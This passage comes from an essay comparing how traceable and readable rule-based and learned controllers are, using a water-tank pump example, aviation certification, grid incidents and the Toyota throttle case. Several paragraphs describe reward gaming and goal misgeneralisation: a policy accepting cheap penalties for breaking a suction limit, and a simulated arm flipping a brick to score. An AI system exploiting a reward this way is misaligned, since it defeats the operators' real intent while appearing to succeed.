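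Cleland-Huang blames both developers and regulators. Developers often add the links at the end of a project to satisfy the regulator, and see them as a burden. Regulators ask for links between almost every pair of document types without clearly explaining what each link is for, and then tend to accept less than they asked for. Researchers described similar failures as early as 1995.

Trace links help people maintain software. Mäder and Egyed (2015), in *Do Developers Benefit from Requirements Traceability When Evolving and Maintaining a Software System?*, gave 71 people maintenance tasks on unfamiliar software, half with trace links and half without. With links, participants worked about 24 per cent faster and produced about 50 per cent more correct solutions. Missing links therefore do make a program more opaque, but engineers who understand the program could write them down, though this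 would take work.

### Faults in the requirements themselves

A perfect trace record shows that the code matches the requirements, but the requirements themselves may be wrong, and serious faults often lie there. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems*, Robyn Lutz (1993) studied 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered a spacecraft arose most often from gaps between the documented requirements and what the system needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the craft. The sample came from integration and system testing, after earlier checks had removed many simple coding mistakes, so it probably overstates the share of requirements faults among all errors, but it is still a fair guide to the faults that remain after careful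 coding.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has studied many accidents involving software, likewise holds that most of them stem from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. One of her cases is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999, most probably because of a false signal. When the lander unfolded its legs high above the surface, the jolt could make the touchdown sensors register a landing. Engineers knew this, and a system-level requirement barred use of the sensors until shortly before landing. But the software requirements derived from it did not mention the false signals. The program stored the early signal and, when it began to use touchdown data about 40 metres up, shut off the engines. A reviewer could have traced the code to its software requirements and found nothing wrong.

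The tank has a similar gap, because no requirement covers a failed sensor. If the level sensor sticks at 3.1 m while the pump is running, neither level rule applies, so the pump keeps running and the tank overflows. Judged by its sensor readings, the program still meets R1, R2 and R3, and it passes all three tests.

### Reasons that nobody wrote down

A trace link also leaves out the reason for a requirement. The record shows that `level < 2.0` implements R2, but not why the limit is 2.0 m. Perhaps the fire service needs that much water in reserve. If an engineer who didn't know this lowered the limit to 1.5 m to save electricity, and updated the requirement, code and test to match, the trace record would still be complete.

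The computer scientist Peter Naur thought that code and documents could never fully record such knowledge. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that programmers mainly produce a "theory" in their heads: an understanding of how the program relates to the world, why each part is as it is, and how to change it well. Naur considered a program dead once the team with that theory had broken up, even if it still ran, because nobody could change it intelligently any more.

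Naur supported this argument with two cases. In the first, a team took over a compiler, a program that translates code for a machine to run, to extend it. The team had the full documentation and personal advice from the original developers, but repeatedly proposed patches that ignored facilities already built into the design. The developers could see at once how to do the same job simply. The second case was a program of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. Programmers who had worked on it for years could diagnose faults from their own knowledge of it, while groups elsewhere, despite documentation and training, kept running into trouble that the experienced programmers could easily explain.

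Naur's two cases show that someone can have every document for a program and still not know the reasons for its design, which is a serious problem for controllers that stay in service for decades. An engineer who inherits such a controller may be no more able to explain a response whose reason has been lost than one that never had a reason. But two cases cannot support Naur's conclusion that rebuilding a program's theory from documents alone is strictly impossible, and people do maintain programs whose authors have left.

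### Where requirements go in a learned controller

The developers of a learned controller specify the reward, the source of the data or simulator, and the criteria the policy must meet before it runs on site, but not the response to each situation. As a result, the detailed design that the machine develops "is not directly traceable to functional needs," according to 2025 slides by SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that publish aviation standards, on their draft standard for machine learning, *ARP6983 / ED-324*.

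In the tank network, people can still trace the requirements as far as the reward, and doing so is instructive:

| Requirement | Term in the reward | When the best-scoring policy could break the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| R1. No pumping with suction under 0.5 bar | −B for each step in breach | When a breach saves more than B |
| R2. Pumping when the level is below 2.0 m | −A for each metre below 2.0 | When waiting for cheaper electricity saves more than the penalty |
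| R3. No pumping above 4.0 m | None | When extra stored water saves money |

The written program prohibited breaking R1, but the reward only deducts a penalty, B, for each step that breaks it. Suppose each step lasts five minutes and the pump uses 2.5 kWh in that time, at €0.10 per kWh at night and €0.40 in the evening. Moving one step of pumping from evening to night saves €0.75. If B is €0.50, a policy that pumps through a drop in suction at night gains a net €0.25 for each step it moves, and training will favour it.

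Raising B to €100 makes every such breach cost more than it saves, but the policy may still not learn to avoid breaches. If suction is low in only one step in 10,000, a policy that ignores suction loses at most €0.01 per step on average. Electricity costs far more, at least €0.25 for each step of pumping, so training may mostly adjust the timing of pumping and hardly change the response to suction.

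The reward omits a term for R3 by mistake. When the price is constant, the cost of electricity discourages pumping above 4.0 m, but when electricity is cheaper at night, the extra water can replace expensive pumping in the evening. If a tank filled to 4.0 m runs low before the evening is over, the best-scoring policy may fill it as close to the brim as the simulator allows. Comparing the requirements with the reward line by line would have caught the mistake before training.

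An engineer can't trace a requirement further, from the reward to the controller. All the reward terms together influenced each of the 81 parameters throughout training, so the engineer can't match a parameter to a single requirement. The controller also no longer has a separate block that enforces the suction limit.

Structural coverage is no substitute, because it can reveal unwanted code only if the tests leave some code unexecuted. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every neuron in a network helps process every input, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage. A stricter measure could require tests in which each hidden unit is active and tests in which it is inactive. For the tank network, 17 well-chosen tests would always be enough, because the first covers one state of each of the 16 units and at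 most 16 more cover the remaining states. But the network can have up to 697 input regions with different formulas, and a dangerous response could be in any region that the 17 tests missed.

### High scores and unintended behaviour

A policy can also score perfectly in training but learn something nobody intended. Suppose suction in the tank's simulator falls below 0.5 bar only between six and eight in the evening, when other users draw on the same main. A policy that never pumps then will never incur the penalty B, but it may have learned to respond to the hour and not to suction. In that case, the pump will run dry if debris blocks the inlet at three in the morning on the real site. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where the learned behaviour matches the intended goal in training but departs from it when circumstances change.

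In other cases, the reward itself is wrong. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack one toy brick on another. One version of the reward depended on the height of the underside of the brick that was meant to go on top. The arm learned to turn that brick over, which raised its underside without stacking it.

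The hotel cooling system of Ali and colleagues shows how both problems can arise in plant control. They decided against an energy bonus that would have rewarded the wrong behaviour. Their first simulator had the effect of the valve backwards for some units, so a policy trained on those units could have earned a high comfort score by closing the valves in hot rooms. The developers found both problems before the policy controlled any valve, so the case is evidence both that such errors arise and that careful people can catch them.

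Rule-based automation can also meet its written requirements and defeat their purpose, as the Mars Polar Lander did. But programmers don't usually look for loopholes in a requirement, whereas a training algorithm tries many policies and keeps whichever scores best. If exploiting a loophole raises the score, training is likely to produce a policy that does so. A reviewer can also read a written rule and ask whether the response it prescribes makes sense, but can learn from the reward only what the designer meant to encourage.

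For this reason, engineers who need assurance about a learned controller usually test its behaviour directly. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, note that common learning methods generally do not guarantee the desired behaviour. They review a kind of testing called falsification, in which a program searches simulated runs for one that breaks a formal requirement. It often relies on a number that measures how close a run came to a breach. For R1, this could be

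```
margin = lowest value of (suction − 0.5) at any time while the pump runs
```

The search changes the conditions to make the margin smaller, and a negative margin means a breach of the requirement. In the tank example, it would find the fault as soon as it tried low suction at three in the morning. But a search that finds nothing proves little, because it may not have tried the dangerous case. The method tests the controller against the requirement as a black box, without examining its parameters, so it works equally well on written code.

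### Tracing the learning process instead

Certification bodies accept that they cannot link requirements to individual weights, and ask developers to trace how the network was produced. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this learning assurance. Its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, defines it as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements and work on data it was not trained on.

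Developers still begin with requirements for safety, function and performance. They then define the model's operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work, and link each condition to any corresponding conditions for the whole system. Other requirements cover the data, including its origin, its accuracy, every processing step, and whether it represents the intended conditions. The personal blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that EASA's latest draft calls the declared range of conditions a "proxy" for traceability. Since a reviewer can no longer trace an output to the rule that produced it, they can check instead whether it arose in conditions for which the developers had prepared the model.

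Some requirements that arise during development do not trace to any higher one. EASA requires developers to validate these "derived" requirements and pass them to the people who assess the whole system's safety. DO-178C treats derived requirements in ordinary software similarly, so even conventional aviation practice allows some details that do not follow from a higher requirement.

The rules are unfinished, and they cover reinforcement learning least. In the 2024 paper, EASA excluded machine learning from the most critical functions for the time being. In November 2025, it proposed its first detailed specifications, which cover systems that assist people or work in teams with them, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according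 to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In June, EASA (2026) also released a further draft of the concept paper for comment, adding reinforcement learning and systems that act with little or no human involvement.

The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard is still a draft, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which now gives a target of 31 December 2026. In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. The standard's first issue covers only networks that learn from examples with known answers, do not change in service, and perform functions no more critical than level C. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

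Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into this scheme because it provides no correct answer for each situation. By contrast, Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can check its suggestions against that algorithm's answers. It only advises, and its criticality is level D. Collins and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed on a way to show that it meets the existing rules. Nobody has a list of correct pump commands for the tank, and its network is useful partly because it may find a schedule that the designers didn't think of.

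Methods for assuring reinforcement learning exist outside these standards. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an established method for building a safety argument about machine learning, and applies it to a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding. The aviation rules do not apply to waterworks or chemical plants, but they are among the most detailed attempts so far to specify what should replace links between requirements and code.

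### What this restores

Learning assurance would catch both mistakes in the tank example. A developer tracing R3 would find that it has no term in the reward. A developer tracing R1 to the data would have to check whether the simulator includes low suction at every hour of the day, and would find that it does not and correct it before training. Someone investigating a burnt-out pump could use the same records to find the same gap. Learning assurance therefore restores the forward links for everything people decided. It also requires developers to record assumptions about operating conditions that people who write rules often leave unstated.

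But good records of a process don't prove that its product is safe. The FAA is concerned that the joint standard places too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model they deploy. It wants evidence about the finished network, such as the size of its errors and its sensitivity to small changes in input. For a network as small as the tank's, an assessor can go further and prove that it meets R1 by checking every region. The proof ties R1 to the controller more strongly than a handful of tests would, but only to the network as a whole.

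Learning assurance does not restore the backward check for behaviour that nobody asked for. A reviewer can check what each line of the written program is for, but the network's parameters have no separate purposes to check. A proof of R1 does not rule out behaviour that no requirement covers. EASA (2026), in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, accepts that requirements may not describe learned behaviour as fully as they describe behaviour in conventional development. An engineer can chart everything the tank network does, but must judge afresh whether each response is acceptable because there is no record of intent to consult.

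This loss comes from learning rather than size, since it occurs even in a network of 81 parameters. Better records would not fix it, because nobody had a separate reason for each number, whereas somebody usually did for each line of a written program. This is a difference in kind, but it is narrower than the contrast between traceable code and untraceable networks suggests. Many written programs also lack usable links to requirements, and no requirement states that a PID loop's proportional gain must be 2.3. Engineers choose that value because the loop then passes its tests, much as a training algorithm sets weights to values that make the policy score well, although the gain, unlike the weights, has a known function.

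The difference matters most to someone who has to change one requirement. If the pump's manufacturer raises the minimum suction from 0.5 to 0.6 bar, the maintenance engineer can trace R1 to a single number in the written program and edit it. The network has no such number, so the engineer has to change the limit in the reward and train the network again.

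## Who reads rule-based code, and how much of it

To raise the suction limit in the written tank program, the maintenance engineer has to open the program, find the right line and understand what it does. A sceptic could object that readable code helps only those who read it, and that hardly anyone reads the code of the controllers they depend on. On this view, an owner who replaces written rules with a learned policy gives up something that hardly anyone used.

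Either premise of the objection could be false. Some people around a controller may read its code. Those who don't may still benefit from its being readable, if a colleague or regulator reads it for them or if its rules are short enough to pass on in conversation.

### Pilots and their autopilots

Operators are the sceptic's best example. They normally work from training, a manual and a display, none of which contains the code. There is good evidence from aviation on how well this prepares them, because researchers can question professional pilots and test them in simulators.

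The Boeing 737-300's flight management system is a computer that can steer the aircraft and control its speed and altitude according to a plan the pilots enter. It has many modes, each with its own targets and logic, and changes between some of them by itself. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, sent a questionnaire about this system to 887 pilots at one airline. The 135 who replied had flown the aircraft for 944 hours on average. About two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots with a surprise to report may have been more likely to reply, so the true shares could be lower. In an earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on that aircraft, about 55 per cent agreed with the first statement and 20 per cent with the second.

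One pilot described a flight on which air traffic control told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew did not change the cruising altitude stored in the computer. At the point where it should have started descending, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. Once the pilots started the descent, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to return to the planned path. The crew eventually worked out that the old altitude was the cause.

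Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen were experienced on the aircraft and six were finishing their training for it. Fewer than six had any trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. But when asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 left out a necessary step. The rule that made it necessary is, in simplified form:

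```
IF autothrottle on AND speed < 64 knots THEN throttles := take-off power
```

A pilot who pulls the throttles back at 40 knots without disconnecting the autothrottle will see them move forward again. Only four pilots immediately said they would disconnect it, and one of them did not know why. The rule behind this is as short as any in the tank program, and anyone who could read code would understand it in seconds, but the pilots had never had occasion to read it.

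An operator who knows the rules may still not know which one is in force. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) had 12 airline pilots fly simulated landing approaches in a mode that holds a chosen angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter secretly engaged a different mode, which made the aircraft descend too fast. Ten of the 12 did not notice before the aircraft was well off its path. They could not have learned of the change by reading the code beforehand, but a clearer display might have alerted them.

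Twenty years after the first of these studies, a joint group from the US Federal Aviation Administration and the industry found that such problems persisted. Its *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) draws on 26 accidents, 20 major incidents, 734 reports from pilots and air traffic staff, and observers' records of 9,155 ordinary flights. Pilots selected a wrong mode in 27 per cent of the accidents, and investigators identified a gap in pilots' knowledge in over 40 per cent. The group chose accidents that involved control of the flight path, so these percentages do not apply to accidents in general. The report also credits automation with much of the improvement in airline safety.

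The group found that calling out and cross-checking each mode did not fully protect crews from confusion. The crews who avoided confusion could anticipate what a mode would do next. Many pilots learn this on the job. In a Boeing survey that the group cites, 42 per cent said they had learned the practical use of the flight management system while flying passengers, and 62 per cent needed three to twelve months to become comfortable with it. Operators could similarly get to know a learned controller by watching what it does.

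The sceptic is largely right that operators don't read the code. Even the manual can omit an important rule, as Boeing's did with the 737 MAX function that pushed the nose down before two fatal crashes. But the pilots who could predict the automation did better than those who could not, so knowing its rules in some form did help them.

### A rule the grid operators did not know

Rule-based controllers also affect people who have neither the manual nor the display. On the evening of 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand suddenly disappeared from the power grid. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and neighbouring states, places the event in the area served by the utility Dominion Energy.

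The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, reconstructed what happened in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. A lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line and caused a lasting short circuit. Protective equipment disconnected the line, and an automatic control then tried to reconnect it three times from each end, in case the fault had cleared. It had not, so the voltage in the area dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second.

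Many of the data centres had a rule that counted dips. With its typical settings, it was:

```
IF there have been 3 voltage dips within 1 minute
THEN switch to backup power and stay there until someone reconnects by hand
```

When the third dip came, about 16 seconds after the first, some 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. Operators had not anticipated this, because they had traditionally planned for the sudden loss of a large generator, not of so much demand. Voltage rose, so they had to switch off equipment that supports it. The event did no serious harm, but NERC warned that the risk would grow as companies built more data centres.

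Both the reconnection control and the counting rule were simple, and each did what its owner wanted. The grid operators did not know about the counting rule because it belonged to other companies. NERC learned of it in a few conversations with the data centres' owners, so the opacity was easy to remove. Until then, the people who could look up the rule had little reason to do so. Power Magazine notes that a data centre's own event log does not show the effects on the grid as a problem.

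Slides from NERC (2025) list raising industry awareness of this "3 strikes you're out" logic as a next step. Awareness has not been enough to stop such events. About 1,500 MW left the grid in the same area in February 2025, and about 3,800 MW in July 2026, the largest such loss PJM has recorded. The 2026 event began with a single fault, so the counting rule may not explain it. According to PJM's preliminary account, many data centres disconnected at once, which raised the voltage and made others disconnect. The chair of PJM's operating committee said the data centres were too sensitive to voltage changes. Enforceable requirements for them to stay connected through such disturbances are not expected until 2027.

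If the data centres had used learned controllers, the grid operators would have been no worse informed on the evening of the first event. The difference would have come afterwards, when NERC asked the owners what their equipment had done and, with rule-based controls, they could answer in one sentence.

### How much engineers and assessors can read

An engineer or assessor may have access to the code but not the time to study it. At 200 lines an hour, reading a program of 280,000 lines once would take 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks. Understanding it well enough to rule out a dangerous fault would take much longer, since the reader also has to work out how distant parts affect one another.

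The time needed also depends on how well earlier engineers documented the code. Trace links speed up the work, as they did in Mäder and Egyed's experiment, but many plants have none, and some run logic that nobody documented.

Few safety programs have had as much outside scrutiny as Toyota's throttle software. After drivers complained of cars accelerating by themselves, the US Congress asked for a study of possible electronic causes, and the country's road safety agency asked NASA for help. According to Tech Briefs' *CodeSonar, Coverity Prevent, and Uno software*, 30 NASA engineers spent ten months on the study and examined more than 280,000 lines of code. They used three static analysis programs, which search code for likely errors without running it. NASA's report, *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), is 177 pages long, and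 its appendix on the software adds another 134.

Thirty engineers working for ten months is 300 months of work, or about 930 lines per engineer per month and fewer than 50 per working day. The engineers also tested the cars' electronics, so reading the software took only part of this time. But at the same rate, one engineer would need about eleven months to read a plant program of 10,000 lines. Few waterworks could justify that unless they were investigating an accident.

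The study did not find an electronic cause. Ray LaHood, who headed the U.S. Department of Transportation, said, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." The department said the only known causes were pedals that stuck and pedals that floor mats could trap.

Two other experts, Philip Koopman and Michael Barr, reached a different conclusion after the software became evidence in a lawsuit. The plaintiffs were Jean Bookout, who had been driving a Toyota, and the family and estate of Barbara Schwarz, who had died (District Court of Oklahoma County, *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings*, 2013). Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of the official inquiry, reports that Koopman and Barr testified for the plaintiffs. They found that the software had more than 10,000 global variables, which are stored values that any part of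 a program can change. They also found a lack of peer review, in which programmers check each other's code. Toyota had not checked the code on a second processor from its supplier Denso, even though its executives had assured Congress that the engine software could not be at fault.

Barr concluded that the failure of one task in the software, called Task X at the trial, more likely than not caused the accident. Task X controlled the throttle, the cruise control and much else. The jury sided with the plaintiffs and awarded $1.5 million in compensation for each victim.

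How far these readers disagreed is disputed. In a statement in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr says NASA never ruled out software as a cause and had only failed to find a specific defect, whereas his own team found one. By that account, LaHood went further than NASA's engineers did. But an engineer who reviewed the trial materials for IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) challenged Barr's account on technical grounds. Car manufacturers have since hired that engineer's company.

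The case partly supports the sceptic. Cars with this software were on the road for years before any outsider examined it, and the company that sold them had not read all of it. The experts who later read it disagreed about whether it had caused a crash, but they could argue over particular tasks and variables that other experts could look up. They could also criticise the program without understanding all of it. Koopman told the court that he didn't "need to see all 10,000 global variables" to recognise a problem, because their number alone showed that the program was hard to check.

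Reviewers of a learned throttle controller could test its responses, perhaps more thoroughly than NASA could test Toyota's software. They could also look for careless work in its training data and test records, but the weights would show few signs of it. In the tank network, for example, a weight of 0.37 looks the same whether it came from a careful simulation or from one with the suction sensor connected backwards.

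### Programs that have outgrown their authors

People worried about programs that nobody understands long before modern machine learning. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum devoted a chapter to "incomprehensible programs" in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. An essay in Eurozine quotes it at length to show that complaints about learned software repeat those made about ordinary software decades earlier.

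Weizenbaum described large systems that teams of programmers had built over many years. By the time such a system came into use, most of its original programmers had left or moved on to other work, and no person or small team could understand how it worked. He thought people would therefore act on a computer's decisions without anyone knowing the criteria behind them. He also thought the system would become almost impossible to change except by adding to it, because a substantial alteration by someone who did not understand it would probably break it.

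Size was part of what made these systems hard to understand, but they did not have to be huge. In 1987, Weizenbaum doubted that anyone could ever properly comprehend Globus, a simulation of the world economy with about 10,000 lines of code. The average iPhone app had about five times as many lines in 2013.

Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, made a related point in 1967. He argued that a programming language forces people to write precise instructions, but they can do so without a precise idea of what the program will do. He added that when several people work on a program, it makes little sense to say it does only what its programmer told it to, since "There isn't any one programmer." Each person may have had a clear intention for one part without anyone having intended the behaviour of the whole.

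This weakens any simple contrast between designed rules and undesigned weights, but it does not show that the two are equally hard to understand. Weizenbaum claimed that no individual or small group understood the whole system. For many purposes nobody needs to, as the suction limit in the 10,000-line tank program showed. But a single question is hard to answer in isolation when the answer depends on hundreds of other values, as it easily could in a program with 10,000 global variables.

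The Eurozine essay also describes how people cope with software they cannot fully understand. In aircraft with electronic flight controls, separate teams write different software for the same function. The systems run side by side, and if one disagrees with two others, the two overrule it. Engineers also test software purely by its inputs and outputs. Neither method requires reading the code, so engineers could use both for learned controllers too. Their use in aviation supports the sceptic's suspicion that people do not rely on reading alone, even where safety matters most.

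### Insiders and outsiders

The comparison so far covers how much people understand. The sceptic could also compare how understanding differs between people, and argue that learned systems are better on this measure.

A vendor's experts can understand the code of ordinary software, but most outsiders cannot criticise it competently even if they obtain a copy. The meaning of a learned model's parameters is obscure even to the people who trained it, so insiders know more than outsiders only about the data, the choice of model and its inputs. Much of that can be explained in plain language, and if the law required companies to disclose it, the public might be better able to question a learned system than a rule-based one.

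The tank example gives this some support. A resident who cannot program would understand little of a 10,000-line PLC program, but could read the requirements and a plain description of the reward, and might well ask why the reward contains nothing about overfilling.

But in the case of the parameters, the gap between insiders and outsiders closes because insiders know less, not because outsiders learn more. That does not help an assessor, who needs to know whether the pump will ever run with low suction when the vendor is equally unsure.

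Insiders also keep advantages that written disclosure would not remove. The vendor of a learned controller can run a million tests overnight in its simulator, while an outsider with only a description of the reward cannot run any. Outsiders can also come to understand written code if they have access and skilled help, as the plaintiffs did in the Toyota case. The argument is therefore stronger for public debate about a controller's purpose than for assessing its safety.

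### Benefits without regular readers

Readable code can be useful even if people don't read it regularly, which the sceptic's argument overlooks. Someone may suddenly need to read a program that nobody has opened for ten years, because a pump has failed, a supplier has closed or a neighbouring system has changed. That person need not be the program's author. NASA's engineers, Barr and Koopman all examined Toyota's software without having written it.

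A few readers can also protect many people who never read the code. If one assessor finds that a later instruction overrides the suction limit, the vendor can correct the program at every site that uses it. This works only if someone eventually reads the code, and the example of Toyota's second processor shows that a company may leave its code unread.

Automatic checkers can also read the whole program each time it changes. For the tank, a checker could list every instruction that sets the pump's output and warn the engineer if one comes after the suction test. It would catch the forgotten line that starts the pump at three in the morning. Such tools find only the kinds of error they are built to detect, and NASA's use of three of them did not settle the dispute about Toyota. Checkers for neural networks exist too, but a proof that is easy for the tank network may be infeasible for a large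 one.

A person can also use a rule without seeing the code, if the rule is short enough to explain. Once NERC knew that three dips in a minute would trigger the data centres' switch to backup power, a grid engineer could calculate how to avoid it. The six dips on 10 July came in three pairs, which began at 0, 16 and 76 seconds. If the reconnection control had waited more than a minute after each pair, no minute would have contained three dips, and the rule would not have triggered the switch. But power would also have taken longer to return to the line after a brief fault. NERC advises grid companies to consider data centres' behaviour when they set these controls.

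A learned controller for the same data centres might respond to the depth and length of each voltage dip, the time since the last one and the charge in the batteries, and it might protect the servers better. But if a grid engineer asked when it would disconnect the data centres, its owner might not have a short answer. The engineer could test it on thousands of simulated faults and still be unsure how it would respond to the next fault.

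The grid engineer benefits from a short, accurate description of the policy, whoever or whatever produced it. The 737's flight management system has written rules, but they interact in so many ways that experienced pilots could not always predict what the system would do. A learned policy can be simple. If charts of the tank network showed that it always starts the pump when the level is below 2.6 m between midnight and 5 a.m., and otherwise only below 2.1 m, an operator could remember that as easily as a written rule.

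Still, people usually write rules they can state, while training does not tend to produce policies that people can state unless engineers design it to. Engineers have to look for a short description of a learned policy after training, and they may not find one. Written rules therefore give an operator a real advantage, but it depends on keeping the rules few and simple.

### When AI does the reading

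People leave old code unread mainly because reading it takes so much skilled labour. AI has greatly reduced the labour needed. By late 2026, AI models could read large programs, explain what their parts do, write tests for them and translate them into other programming languages, much faster than human engineers.

An AI tool could cut the time needed to review an old controller from months to days. Suppose an engineer inherits a 10,000-line program for the tank and asks the tool what can start the pump. The tool lists five instructions, including that forgotten line, with the line number and conditions for each. The engineer can then check five passages instead of 10,000 lines. If the tool missed a sixth, an ordinary text search for the pump's name would probably find it.

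Checking remains important because a convincing explanation may not describe how a system works. The Eurozine essay gives the example of software from 2016 that identified birds in photographs and gave reasons, such as a yellow body and a black cheek patch. One program identified the bird, and a second then produced a description that people would find plausible, rather than an account of how the first had reached its answer.

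An AI tool could make the same sort of mistake about a control program. But if its explanation is that line 4,210 starts the pump at low level, an engineer can read that line and test it. If its explanation is that a neural network starts the pump early because electricity is cheap, the engineer has no such line to read and can only vary the network's inputs, which checks the explanation only for the cases tried.

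AI tools can make learned controllers easier to assess too. They can reduce the work of measuring what a network does by writing simulations, searching for conditions that break a requirement and summarising the results. For a written controller, they can also reduce the work of reading the code, so they probably help more there.

It also weakens the sceptic's argument. If people left code unread because reading it took too much work, its readability had little practical value. As reading becomes easier, more owners and assessors can benefit from that readability, and an owner who replaces the code with weights gives up more than before. AI can also make a tangled program less opaque by rewriting it as separate modules, each with a clear purpose. Engineers would have to test the new version thoroughly before letting it run a plant, since a small change in timing or in what happens after a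 power cut could damage equipment.

The code may not record why the tank's limit is 2.0 m, and it does not show that an electrician once swapped two sensors. However well a tool reads the code, someone still has to get these facts from old records, an inspection of the equipment or the people who have worked there.

Lack of access can also prevent people from understanding a controller, even when reading its code takes little work. An AI tool could have explained the data centres' counting rule in seconds, but the grid operators did not have the settings to give it. It could have gone through the code on Toyota's second processor, but only if Denso had handed the code over. Owners who want to use AI tools to read their controllers' source code will need contracts that give them the code and the right to show it to others.

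## Taking a controller apart into pieces with separate jobs

An owner who obtains a controller's source code still has to understand it, and engineers do that one part at a time. They work out what the code for the pump does, for example, then go on to the next part. Dividing a system into parts that people can understand separately and then together is called decomposition. The second claimed difference between rule-based and learned controllers is that rule-based code can be decomposed this way and a network's weights cannot.

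### Weak links between parts

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) is the classic account of when decomposition works. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its parts are weak but not negligible. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. It does depend on them in the long run, but only on their aggregate behavior, so someone studying that part can replace the rest of the system with a few totals or averages.

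Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have evened out but the rooms still differ, and after a few days the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. For a row of four cubicles, two in room A and two in room B, the rates of heat flow between neighbours might be:

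```
        A1     A2     B1     B2
A1      –      8      0      0
A2      8      –      0.1    0
B1      0      0.1    –      8
B2      0      0      8      –
```

The large numbers form two blocks, one for each room. Once the cubicles in each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building behaves.

Decomposition can save a lot of work. Simon imagined a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief who tried combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicked at its correct setting, the thief could solve the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts.

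The tank program divides in much the same way. The suction rule never uses the level. The level rules depend on suction only through whether the suction test has already switched the pump off, so an engineer studying them can ignore the pressure reading itself. Each rule also has a job that is easy to state, such as protecting the pump or preventing an overflow.

### Which hidden unit protects the pump?

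The tank network also has to keep the pump from running without water, so an engineer might ask which of its 16 hidden units does this. The engineer can chart each unit alone, because the units form a single layer and none receives input from another. But the pump runs only if the sum of all 16 contributions and a constant is above zero, and the engineer can learn little about that sum from one unit's chart.

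Suppose the level is 1.5 m, suction is 0.4 bar and it is three in the morning. Twelve units and the constant together contribute +6, because the tank is low and electricity is cheap. The other four units contribute −2 each. The engineer tests what these four do by removing some of them:

```
6 − 2 − 2 − 2 − 2 = −2     all four present: pump off
6 − 2 − 2 − 2     =  0     any one removed:  pump off
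6 − 2 − 2         = +2     any two removed:  pump runs dry
```

An engineer who removed only one unit at a time would conclude that none of the four mattered, but removing two shows that they protect the pump together. The same four units might also hold the pump back at eight in the evening, when suction is normal but electricity is expensive, in which case "protects the pump" would describe only part of what they do.

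Training could have produced a neater network, in which one unit contributes nothing at normal suction and a large negative number at low suction. It could also have produced a network with that unit split into two identical halves. Both networks would run the pump in exactly the same way, and the reward depends only on how the pump runs, so it does not favour the network whose parts are easier to name. The engineer can determine whether the network protects the pump by checking every region of its inputs, but there may be no definite answer as to which unit protects it.

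With 16 units, a computer can try removing every possible group, since there are only 65,536. With 256 units, there are about 10^77 groups, which is too many to try, so the engineer would need some idea of which ones to test.

### Written functions that conflict

Parts of a written program usually have names, but a name describes what a part does on its own. Telephone engineers use the term "feature interaction" for functions that work alone but conflict when combined. For example, call waiting plays a tone when a second call arrives, while call forwarding on busy sends that call to another number. If a customer has both, a second call triggers two incompatible responses.

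The tank program can conflict with a copy of itself. Suppose two tanks draw on the same main, each with its own pump and program. Suction is 0.65 bar with both pumps off, 0.55 bar with one running and 0.45 bar with both running. If both levels fall below 2.0 m, both pumps start, suction drops to 0.45 bar, and both programs stop their pumps. The pressure recovers, but the levels are still low, so both pumps start again. This continues until somebody intervenes or a motor overheats. Every line of both programs is correct, and the programs share no code or wiring, but each changes the water pressure that the other measures.

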